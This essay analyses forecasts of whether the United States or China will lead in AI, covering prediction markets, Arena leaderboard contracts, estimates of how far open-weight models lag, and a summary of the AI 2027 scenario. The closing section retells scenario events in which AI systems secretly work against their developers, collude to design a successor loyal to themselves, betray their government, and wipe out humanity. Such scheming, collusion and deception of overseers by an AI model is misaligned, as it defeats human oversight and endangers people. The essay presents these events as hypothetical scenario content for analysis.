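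At a panel in Beijing on 10 January 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question" and answered 20%, which he considered "already very optimistic". Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was "quite high" but gave no number. He argued that China replicates new discoveries very quickly and often improves on them, as it has with electric cars.

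Press reports describe Lin's estimate differently, and none of the outcomes they describe is the same as building AGI first. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported a less than 20% chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) also reported less than 20%, but for doing so "through fundamental breakthroughs", which would exclude a company that did so by copying well and building cheaply. In March, after Lin had left Alibaba, Caixin Global (2026) reported about 20% for China producing "a world-leading AI company", and there can be several of those at once.

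### Two numbers that are easy to misread

One forum writer who assessed China's importance in AI concluded that the United States was much more likely than China to create transformative AI first, especially if it arrived within five to 15 years, and put "70%" after the sentence. A commenter pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the 70% assumed the short timeline, and suggested giving one probability that the United States would be first overall and another that it would be first if timelines were short.

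The two could differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives within 15 years. She gives the United States an 85% chance of being first if it does and 55% if it doesn't. Her overall figure is

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.70,

so she could honestly publish 85% or 70%. The forum writer may also have meant something else, namely 70% confidence in the claim that the United States is "much more likely" to win. Someone who is 70% sure that the American chance is 90%, and otherwise thinks it is 50%, should put it at 78% overall.

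The writer admitted writing the sentences first and adding the percentages afterwards. The commenter also couldn't tell which claim a 65% applied to in a sentence that made three: that China could still matter in second or third place, that second place might mean being only a year or two behind, and that the gap would probably grow. When asked, the writer gave them separate probabilities of 90%, 90% and 80%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, so the original number was for the whole sentence.

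Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* is more misleading, because the market is about whether either country will announce AGI, not which will do so first. It settles YES if a government body, major research organisation or established technology company in either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, and NO otherwise. The price of 60%, from three traders, is therefore a forecast that there will be an announcement by then, and doesn't indicate which country is more likely to make it. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI covers almost the same event, and its price for an announcement before 2031 was 73% in June 2026.

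### Forecasts that a Chinese model will top a ranking

Other forecasts concern public rankings, mainly Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In late November 2024, the consensus forecast on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 24% chance that a Chinese model would rank in Arena's top three within 12 months, down from about 27% at the end of October. According to *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* from State of AI, an annual report on the field, Chinese models had reached the top five by 2026, but none had taken and held first place. State of AI predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major ranking, but gave no probability.

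Polymarket traders doubted that a Chinese company would have the top AI model in 2026. On 11 May, Orrery's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* showed a price of 2%. Polymarket Explorer's undated page *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* showed 8%. The contracts also have different rules. A tie for first place was enough in the June contract, according to Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, while the December contract requires a strictly higher score than every rival. Both prices are below 10%, the range where it is least clear how well prices match probabilities.

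Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) used a vaguer standard and produced a very different number. Its 37 forecasters gave an 81% chance. The question opened on 11 January 2024 and resolved Yes on 15 February, almost three years before its deadline. Evidently, a model could count as "frontier" on Metaculus while being far from first place on Arena.

### How far behind Chinese models are

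Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 39 Arena points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. As State of AI summarises it, the index concluded that the gap had effectively closed. Arena ratings work much like Elo ratings, so a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

The 2.7% is less informative because the ratings' zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, users' expected preferences would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to about 1.6%.

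Other sources measure the gap on different scales. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and also called it the lowest on record. Both reported lows are higher than Stanford's figure for March, so they can't be on Stanford's scale.

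A lag in months is easier to interpret. Researchers usually calculate it for open-weight models, which anyone can download, by finding when a closed model first performed as well. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough guide to China's position. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that makes models from different years comparable. The research group Epoch AI used its own index of general ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks models can handle, measured by how long they take a person. *How far behind are open models?* separated benchmarks with published questions from those with secret ones. Two press articles estimated China's lag directly. Volz and Metz (2026), in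 *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, summarised Western experts' views, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a longer lag in future.

| Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
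| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Volz and Metz | Western experts' usual estimate, September 2026 | About 6 months |
| Ahmed | Possible lag, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to be cautious about the shorter estimates of China's lag. Developers can train a model on published questions, or on close imitations of them, which raises its score more than its ability. Chinese models may therefore be further behind on unfamiliar work than on public benchmarks.

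Raschka's number also depends on the day it is measured. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until an open-weight model with a higher score appears. The lag at release has not declined steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind in 2024, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 later started 130 days behind and Kimi K3 started 95 days behind. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the United States trails China in open models even though it leads in closed ones.

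In *Prediction*, Dborin used a trend in benchmark scores to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Mozilla's figures suggest a later date. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the failure of Dborin's forecast is a reason not to rely on this extrapolation.

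Catching up with an older model is much easier than taking the lead. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, defined as 160 on Epoch's index, by March 2027. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so a Chinese model could meet this deadline while nine months behind. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 by November but still trailed the newer Fable 5.2 by 337 points to 368. In April, Sentinel had expected an open-source model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos around 15 December 2026. A reader asked how the two forecasts fitted together, and whether the threshold or the forecasters' opinions had changed. The forecasts also cover different events, since the 73% estimate is for Chinese models, open or closed, while the April forecast was for open-source models from any country.

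The gap in computing power is much larger. Lin estimated at the Beijing panel that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China. If Chinese computing power grew fourfold a year, it would take about 20 months to reach the present American level from a tenth of it and about 40 months from a hundredth, though the United States would have more by then.

### Why analysts read the same gap differently

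In September 2026, ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that China was closing the gap. Ten weeks later, Ahmed warned that Chinese models might fall further behind. A single release can support either view, depending on which American model it is compared with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July, the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12.

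Some of the disagreement is about models that nobody outside the companies has seen. Raschka says labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company keeps a model in-house for four months and a Chinese company releases a matching one as soon as it is ready, the releases could be three months apart when the real gap is seven. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, told the Beijing conference that the gap might still be widening, because most American models are closed and Chinese developers were comparing themselves with what they could see. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have less reason to if they depend on open releases to win users.

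Chinese companies may stay three months behind for years and still have little chance of being first if they keep up mainly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers without having its weights. They can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the threats to Chinese labs, though it may be hard to enforce. After reports that OpenAI and Google had sold AI models to blacklisted Chinese groups, a reader of Sentinel's blog explained that Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had been using the models commercially. Yao's comments suggest that copying isn't the only way Chinese teams can keep up, because he thought they could work out most proven methods for themselves within months. He thought they lacked enough people willing to take risks on unproven methods, which is a more serious weakness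 in a race to build something new.

Analysts disagree about export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, partly because the controls may affect research before they affect products. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the controls didn't seem to be slowing Chinese companies, and neither did a brief ban on overseas access to Fable 5. But Lin said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into the next generation of models. A company in his position can release good models today and still fall behind in the research that leads to AGI. He also thought scarcity might help, because companies with plenty of chips waste some of them and have little incentive to make their software and hardware work well together.

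China's strengths would take longer to matter. Yao thought China had a strong advantage in electricity and infrastructure, and that its main bottlenecks were software and chip production, especially lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Cheap power is of limited use without chips. If China solves the chip problem in ten years, its chance of being first depends heavily on whether AGI takes longer than that, which is a good reason for the forum commenter to have wanted a separate estimate for short timelines.

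Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that China is not bound to catch up, and that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Closed labs may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, and revenue pays for further investment. Yao similarly said that business customers are more willing to pay for AI in the United States. But Yang Qiang, a professor on the same panel, recalled that the internet also began in America and that China soon produced world-leading applications such as WeChat.

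### Why being first is not the same as dominating

A forecast that the United States will be first combines the chances of competing American companies. If Google built AGI in March, OpenAI and Anthropic in April, and a Chinese company in June, the United States would have come first, second and third, but its government might control none of the three American systems.

The measured lag is also short compared with the leads that people have called decisive. Reviewing his own argument, Kokotajlo thought a lead of four months to three years would probably be enough in a slow takeoff. Raschka's 93 days falls below that range, and most of the other estimates fall near the bottom of it. The lag could grow if Americans stopped releasing their best models, or shrink once the first AGI existed, because everyone else would then know it was possible and have something to copy or steal. To dominate,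 the leader would have to use its extra months to gain power over a nuclear-armed state with an enormous industrial base.

The country more likely to build AGI first may not be much more likely to dominate. Suppose a forecaster gives the United States an 80% chance of building AGI first and China 15%. She thinks China would be first only if AGI took a long time, and by then it would have its own advanced chips as well as more factories and electricity. She therefore gives China a 20% chance of dominating if it is first, and the United States 5%. The chance of dominating by being first is then 4% for the United States and 3% for China, although she thinks the United States is more than five times as likely to be first.

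## Short-term markets on which company has the best model

Traders also bet on which company will have the top-ranked public model at the end of a given month or year. In early December 2026, they gave Google about an 86% chance of finishing the year in first place. Having the best public model is far short of dominance, but these contracts settle within months, so their results show how often the leader changes and how often the favourite loses.

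### How the contracts work

Polymarket and Kalshi both settle these bets using Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Arena had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models by September 2025, according to Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors.

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so Arena adjusts its scores for style by default. The main contracts use the unadjusted scores. Polymarket also offered a contract on the adjusted scores for December 2025 (Accrue, *Which company has top AI model end of December?*), so different companies could win the two contracts.

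DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives the rules for the monthly contracts that settle on 31 December 2026:

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Traders bet on | A company | A named model |
| Time of the check | Noon in New York | 10 a.m. in New York |
| Main criterion | Rank | "Rank (UB)" |
| Tie-breaks, in order | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of companies | Score, then number of votes, then earlier release |

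A Polymarket bet on Google wins if any Google model ranks first. A Kalshi bet on Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in late November, loses if Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon overtakes it. Kalshi also has a year-end contract on companies, which it lists by brand (Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT).

"UB" stands for upper bound. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margin of error, so ties are common. On 24 November Carbon had 1,539 points and another Google model, Argon, had 1,528. If each score had a margin of six points, Carbon's true score could be as low as 1,533 and Argon's as high as 1,534, so both would rank first. Kalshi would then pay out on Carbon because it has the higher score. Under an earlier, harsher rule in *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a contract on the app of the brokerage Robinhood, a tie for first place meant that every outcome settled No.

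Traders staked about $202 million on Polymarket's monthly contracts from August 2025 to October 2026, and about $12 million on Kalshi's contracts for named models. A large volume doesn't always mean traders have thought hard about who will win. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* lists $7.5 million staked on the November 2025 contract, including $2.7 million on Mistral, a French company that was unlikely to win. Some of those traders were probably betting against Mistral for a tiny but nearly certain profit.

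### Prices for the end of 2026

Kalshi's year-end contract had drawn $3.6 million by May 2026. Polymarket's had drawn only $10,000 from 89 traders by June, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, so Kalshi's prices are the better guide. The January prices come from Solflare, the March prices from PredictMarketCap (a site that compares prediction markets), the May prices from Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, and the December prices from Robinhood's *Prediction markets*.

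| Date | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 51% | | | 24% |
| 24 March 2026 | 26% | 48% | 14% | 11% |
| May 2026 | 18% | 58% | 17% | 6% |
| Early December 2026 | 86% | 9% | 3% | |

Google went from favourite to a distant second and back to favourite within a year. Its price on Polymarket's thinly traded year-end contract was 12 cents at the end of July, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?*. Neither Robinhood nor DeFi Rate listed a price for any date in 2027.

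In January 2026, *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) had Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%. At noon on 31 March an Anthropic model was first, so each Anthropic contract paid $1 and the others paid nothing. A trader who had bought 1,000 Anthropic contracts for $36 would have received $1,000, a profit of $964 before fees. A trader who had bought 1,000 Google contracts for $790 would have received nothing. The Anthropic trader could also have sold a week early at 97 cents a contract, giving up $30 to avoid the risk of a last-minute upset.

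The second trader need not have expected Anthropic to win. Anyone who put its chance above 3.6% had reason to buy.

### Who has finished first

DeFi Rate's list of settled contracts covers 15 months:

| Month-ends | Company in first place | Model that won on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, from March in its "thinking" version |
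| July 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 Max |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed |
| October 2026 | Google | None of those listed |

The leading company changed twice and the leading model at least five times. On 24 November, traders gave Google a 97% chance of winning that month too. In three of the months, every contract Kalshi listed paid nothing because the winning model wasn't on the list.

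Favourites did badly when traders chose them months ahead. In *Prediction markets*, a newsletter article from late December 2025, Kubinec wrote that in November 2024, when Kalshi opened its contract for the end of 2025, OpenAI was the favourite. Google won. At the time of the article, traders gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and 65% at the end of June. Anthropic led on both dates. By late March, traders correctly favoured Anthropic for June, at 57%.

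The favourite lost in three of the four forecasts, but the March and June losses have the same cause. Anthropic took the lead in the first week of February, when Robinhood's *Best AI this week* priced Claude at 99 cents, and kept it until the autumn. A favourite at 74% should also lose about one time in four, so these results can't show that the prices were badly calibrated.

The monthly results give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. The company in first place changed in two of the 14 steps from one month-end to the next, so it kept its place about six times in seven. At that rate, the chance of leading for six more months without a break is

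(6/7)⁶ ≈ 0.40.

The 65% chance that traders gave Google for June looks high by comparison, even allowing for the possibility that it would lose the lead and regain it. That judgment relies partly on hindsight, because one of the two changes used in the calculation is the one that surprised the traders.

Traders also expected more companies to take the lead. In January 2026, Solflare showed a 65% chance that xAI would have a top-ranked model at some point in the year, and 54% for OpenAI. Neither was in first place at the end of any month from January to October, though either could have led for a few days between month-ends. In May, a similar Polymarket contract, *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, put Google's chance at 77%, while Kalshi put its chance of being first on 31 December itself at only 18%. Apparently traders thought Google would probably regain the lead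 and then lose it again.

### Why another ranking can have another leader

On 17 November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A week later, Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places on Arena. Artificial Analysis combines scores on hard tests, many in science and programming, while Arena ranks models by which answers its visitors prefer. If most visitors ask questions that every leading model can answer correctly, their votes will depend largely on tone and presentation.

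The two rankings also put different Anthropic models first. Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in April with a score of 57, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*. On Arena, the older Opus 4.6 was still first at the end of June.

The companies rank differently again on programming. Kalshi has a contract on LiveBench, a benchmark whose operators regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, reported the coding scores in late August. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, OpenAI had four of the top six models, and Google's best was sixteenth with 78.89. Traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance of coming first, but a panel of eight experts gave it a median of only 35%, just behind OpenAI's 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought a new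 OpenAI model built for coding was the most likely cause of a change in the ranking.

The panel also estimated a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. One such company, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place with a model it made by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Rankings also depend on which models people are allowed to use. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it three days later because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July, so it was unavailable when the June contracts settled.

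### What changes at the top imply about dominance

These results are evidence against a lasting lead in public models. Google and Anthropic each overtook the other within months, and a small improvement can be enough to take first place. On 24 November, only 16 points separated first from third on Arena, which means users would prefer the first model to the third in about 52% of comparisons.

If the lead kept changing hands at the same rate, a company's chance of finishing first for 60 months in a row would be (6/7)⁶⁰, or about 0.01%. But people who expect one company to dominate usually think the rate will change. They expect a company whose AI does most of its research to improve faster than its rivals and stop losing the lead. Results from before a company reaches that stage can't test this prediction.

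A public ranking could also miss such a change while it was happening. Suppose two companies have equally good public models, and one of them builds a much better model that doubles the speed of its research. If it keeps that model in-house for a year, it does as much research in that year as it would have done in two at the old pace. Meanwhile, its rival releases a slightly better product and takes first place on Arena.

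A company may also fall behind in public rankings because it has chosen to slow down. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If Anthropic loses ground on Arena in 2027, this slowdown could be part of the reason.

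Prices may contain a little information about unreleased models, because some traders seem to have inside knowledge. In December 2025, The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts had together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. But an employee who could profit by betting on an upcoming launch has little reason to bet on a model that the company doesn't plan to release.

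A contract on the size of a company's lead would be more useful here than one on which company leads. Kalshi (2024) filed terms with the American regulator for a contract on how many Elo points would separate the best OpenAI model from the best Google model. That contract would still exclude anything the two companies hadn't released.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue have a longer record, and most of the errors are in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, included his own forecasts:

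| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
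| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On the programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% was well above the average for the panel's experts, its superforecasters and the public. AI scored more than double that a year before the forecast date. The mathematics forecast, the median from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, was off by about 28 years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

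Todd traced his errors on benchmarks to two mistakes. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. Second, he didn't fully appreciate that steady progress tends to multiply low scores. If progress doubles a model's score from 2% to 4%, an equal step from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

Some forecasts were close or too high. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, although that scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

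The six misses in the table are not independent, because faster general progress would make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue too low together. A slowdown could make the next set too high. Todd also chose which forecasts to examine, though he included several that embarrassed him.

This record is mainly a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2032 and, if it arrives, a 10% chance that one company or country dominates, for an overall estimate of 4%. If she raises the 40% to 60% because of this record, the overall estimate rises to 6%, but the 10% stays the same. Faster progress might give rivals less time to catch up, or it might bring several companies to AGI at almost the same time, and none of Todd's comparisons shows which is more likely.

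Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to that 10%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It lists conditional questions, such as the chance of dominance given AGI, among those on which AI systems' skill is still unproven.

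## Leads and outcomes in published scenarios

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a detailed story about one way the future could go. In it, the leading American company is only two months ahead of China when the company's AI becomes better than people at AI research. The story has two endings, and the winning company does not rule alone in either. In one, an AI that nobody controls wipes out humanity. In the other, a committee of American executives and officials controls the world's most powerful AI.

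### One path among many

A scenario is far less likely than the kind of outcome it illustrates because all of its details have to come true, as with Hanson's list of requirements for foom. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has only about an 11% chance. Many other stories could end the same way, so a forecaster could give this story 11% and its ending 50% without contradiction.

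*AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. In one, Chinese agents steal an American AI model in February 2027 by copying about 4% of it from each of roughly 25 servers, in under two hours. If they stole it in April by another method, the scenario would be wrong about the theft, but the race might still end the same way.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. They present it as one of many possible futures, and compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They still described a specific strategy because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they said only that such an AI would find some way to win.

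### OpenBrain and DeepCent

The leading company in the scenario is OpenBrain, an invented name that avoids singling out a real company. In late 2025 its competitors are three to nine months behind. Its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional.

Both companies use AI to speed up their research. The scenario measures the speedup with a multiplier for progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capable AI. A multiplier of 10 means a company makes as much of this progress in one month as it would in ten months without AI.

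| Date | DeepCent's lag | Computing power for AI | OpenBrain's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 6 months | China has 12% of the world's total | 1.5 |
| Early 2027, when China steals a model | | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent | 3 |
| August 2027 | 2 months | OpenBrain 20%, China 10% | 25 (DeepCent's is 10) |
| September to October 2027 | 2 months | | 50 |
| Race ending, November 2027 | 3 months | | |
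| Slowdown ending, late 2027 | None | OpenBrain 50%, China 10% | 20 |
| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | Slightly behind | | 200 (DeepCent's is 150) |

OpenBrain's American competitors fall further behind than DeepCent does. In July 2027 they release systems nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which suggests a lag of about six months. Together they have around half of the world's computing power for AI, but they work separately, and none has a stolen copy of OpenBrain's model.

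In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain and losing ground because its models are too weak to help much with research. It then stays competitive by stealing the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up OpenBrain's trained model. By August 2027 it is only two months behind, although it still works at half OpenBrain's pace because it is short of computing power.

DeepCent gets this boost only once. The American government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and later catches the last Chinese spy, so DeepCent has to train its next models itself. In the race ending, its lag is back up to three months by November.

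AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, believes no American AI project is on track to be secure by 2027 against model theft by a foreign state. If so, how far a rival lags may depend as much on when it last stole a model as on the quality of its own research.

### Who holds power at the end

In September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, begins secretly working against the company to make the next model loyal to Agent-4. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence of this, and a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

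In the race ending of AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its interests, and the American government comes to depend on Agent-5's advice. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president to refuse because they are winning.

Agent-5 has a three-month lead over its Chinese rival but never defeats it. Both countries spend 2028 building robots and weapons under the direction of their AIs. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace agreement that would replace them both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Humans believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the two AIs. In 2030, it kills humanity with biological weapons.

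This leaves one AI in sole control, which would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, but no company or country dominates. Going from superintelligence to control of the world takes more than two years, because factories take longer to build than software. A rival three months behind can build many factories in that time.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* begins when the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's.

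The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. OpenBrain then regains a small lead. In this ending, computing power matters more than the original lead, which has disappeared by the time the United States starts to win.

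OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4, in April 2028. Three months later, China's AI secretly offers to betray its own government. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI will get the rest. In 2030 the AIs help bring down the Chinese government without bloodshed, and countries join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is clearly under American control.

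That government has an enlarged committee behind it, made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. According to the scenario's appendix on who rules the future, this arrangement can't last. The committee must either hand control of the AIs to democratic institutions or use the AIs to subvert democracy, in which case it could probably keep power indefinitely. The appendix treats both outcomes as plausible.

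The United States therefore dominates the Earth in this ending, but it is less clear that any single actor does. OpenBrain has a lot of influence, but it shares control with the government and executives from companies it absorbed. A committee of rivals might split, and a hostile AI still owns part of space.

AI Futures Project expects the leading country in a race to superintelligence to gain a decisive technological and military advantage "by default". It thinks other countries will then have to choose between war, a deal and what amounts to surrender. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander suggests that China could give up, attack American datacentres or negotiate if it expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months before it did. A short lead could therefore start a war before the leading country had a decisive advantage.

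### What a two-month lead is worth

Two months is a short lead by ordinary standards, but a company can do far more research in that time when AI does most of the work. Suppose OpenBrain has had a multiplier of 25 for two months, and DeepCent is now where OpenBrain was at the start of them. OpenBrain's lead is worth

2 × 25 = 50 months

of progress in algorithms at the pace of people working without AI. With no speed-up, it would have been worth two months.

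The next table shows what happens if the multipliers then stay fixed, assuming the two companies would progress equally fast without AI.

| OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Time for DeepCent to reach OpenBrain's present level | OpenBrain's lead by then, in months of human-paced research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 5 months | 125 |
| 25 | 25 | 2 months | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 month | 50 |

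If DeepCent is slower, it falls further behind in both time and research. If it matches OpenBrain's speed, the lead stops growing. If both companies double their speed at the same time, OpenBrain is still 50 months of research ahead, but DeepCent can do that research in one month. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument about slow takeoff left out this effect.

The companies in *AI 2027* speed up at different times because each uses its own models to accelerate its research. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. If DeepCent keeps following OpenBrain's path two months later, the lead stays at two months but represents more and more research. After OpenBrain has spent two months at a multiplier of 50, its lead equals 100 months of research at a multiplier of 1. DeepCent's shortage of computing power makes it fall behind even faster.

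These figures overstate the difference between the companies' AI systems. According to the scenario, only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of 25 therefore makes overall progress about 13 times as fast ((25 + 1) ÷ 2), so two months would bring about 26 months of ordinary progress.

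The leader could also run out of improvements to find. In the scenario's example, people would take five to ten years to reach the limits of a line of research, while AI with a multiplier of 100 would take 18 to 37 days. A rival two months behind on the same path would catch up two months after the leader reached those limits, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop it.

### How likely the authors think it is

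*AI 2027* gives no probability for either of its endings, but it indicates that the race ending is more plausible than the slowdown ending. The race ending was written first, based on what seemed most likely to happen. The slowdown ending was then written as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. An appendix adds that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily people can give AI the goals they intend.

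Most of their published estimates are about dates. When the scenario came out, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still think there is a 65% chance that AGI will come later.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median estimate of 2030 for AI that could do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer. In the scenario, this happens in March 2027. In July 2025 the team moved its median for this milestone a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November it added a note to the scenario to correct readers who thought the team had predicted AGI in exactly 2027.

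AI Futures Project's second scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), still called 2027 one of the most likely years for AGI to arrive. It argued that many of the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on the speed of takeoff than on when AGI arrives. A later date for AGI is therefore little reason to lower the chance of either ending.

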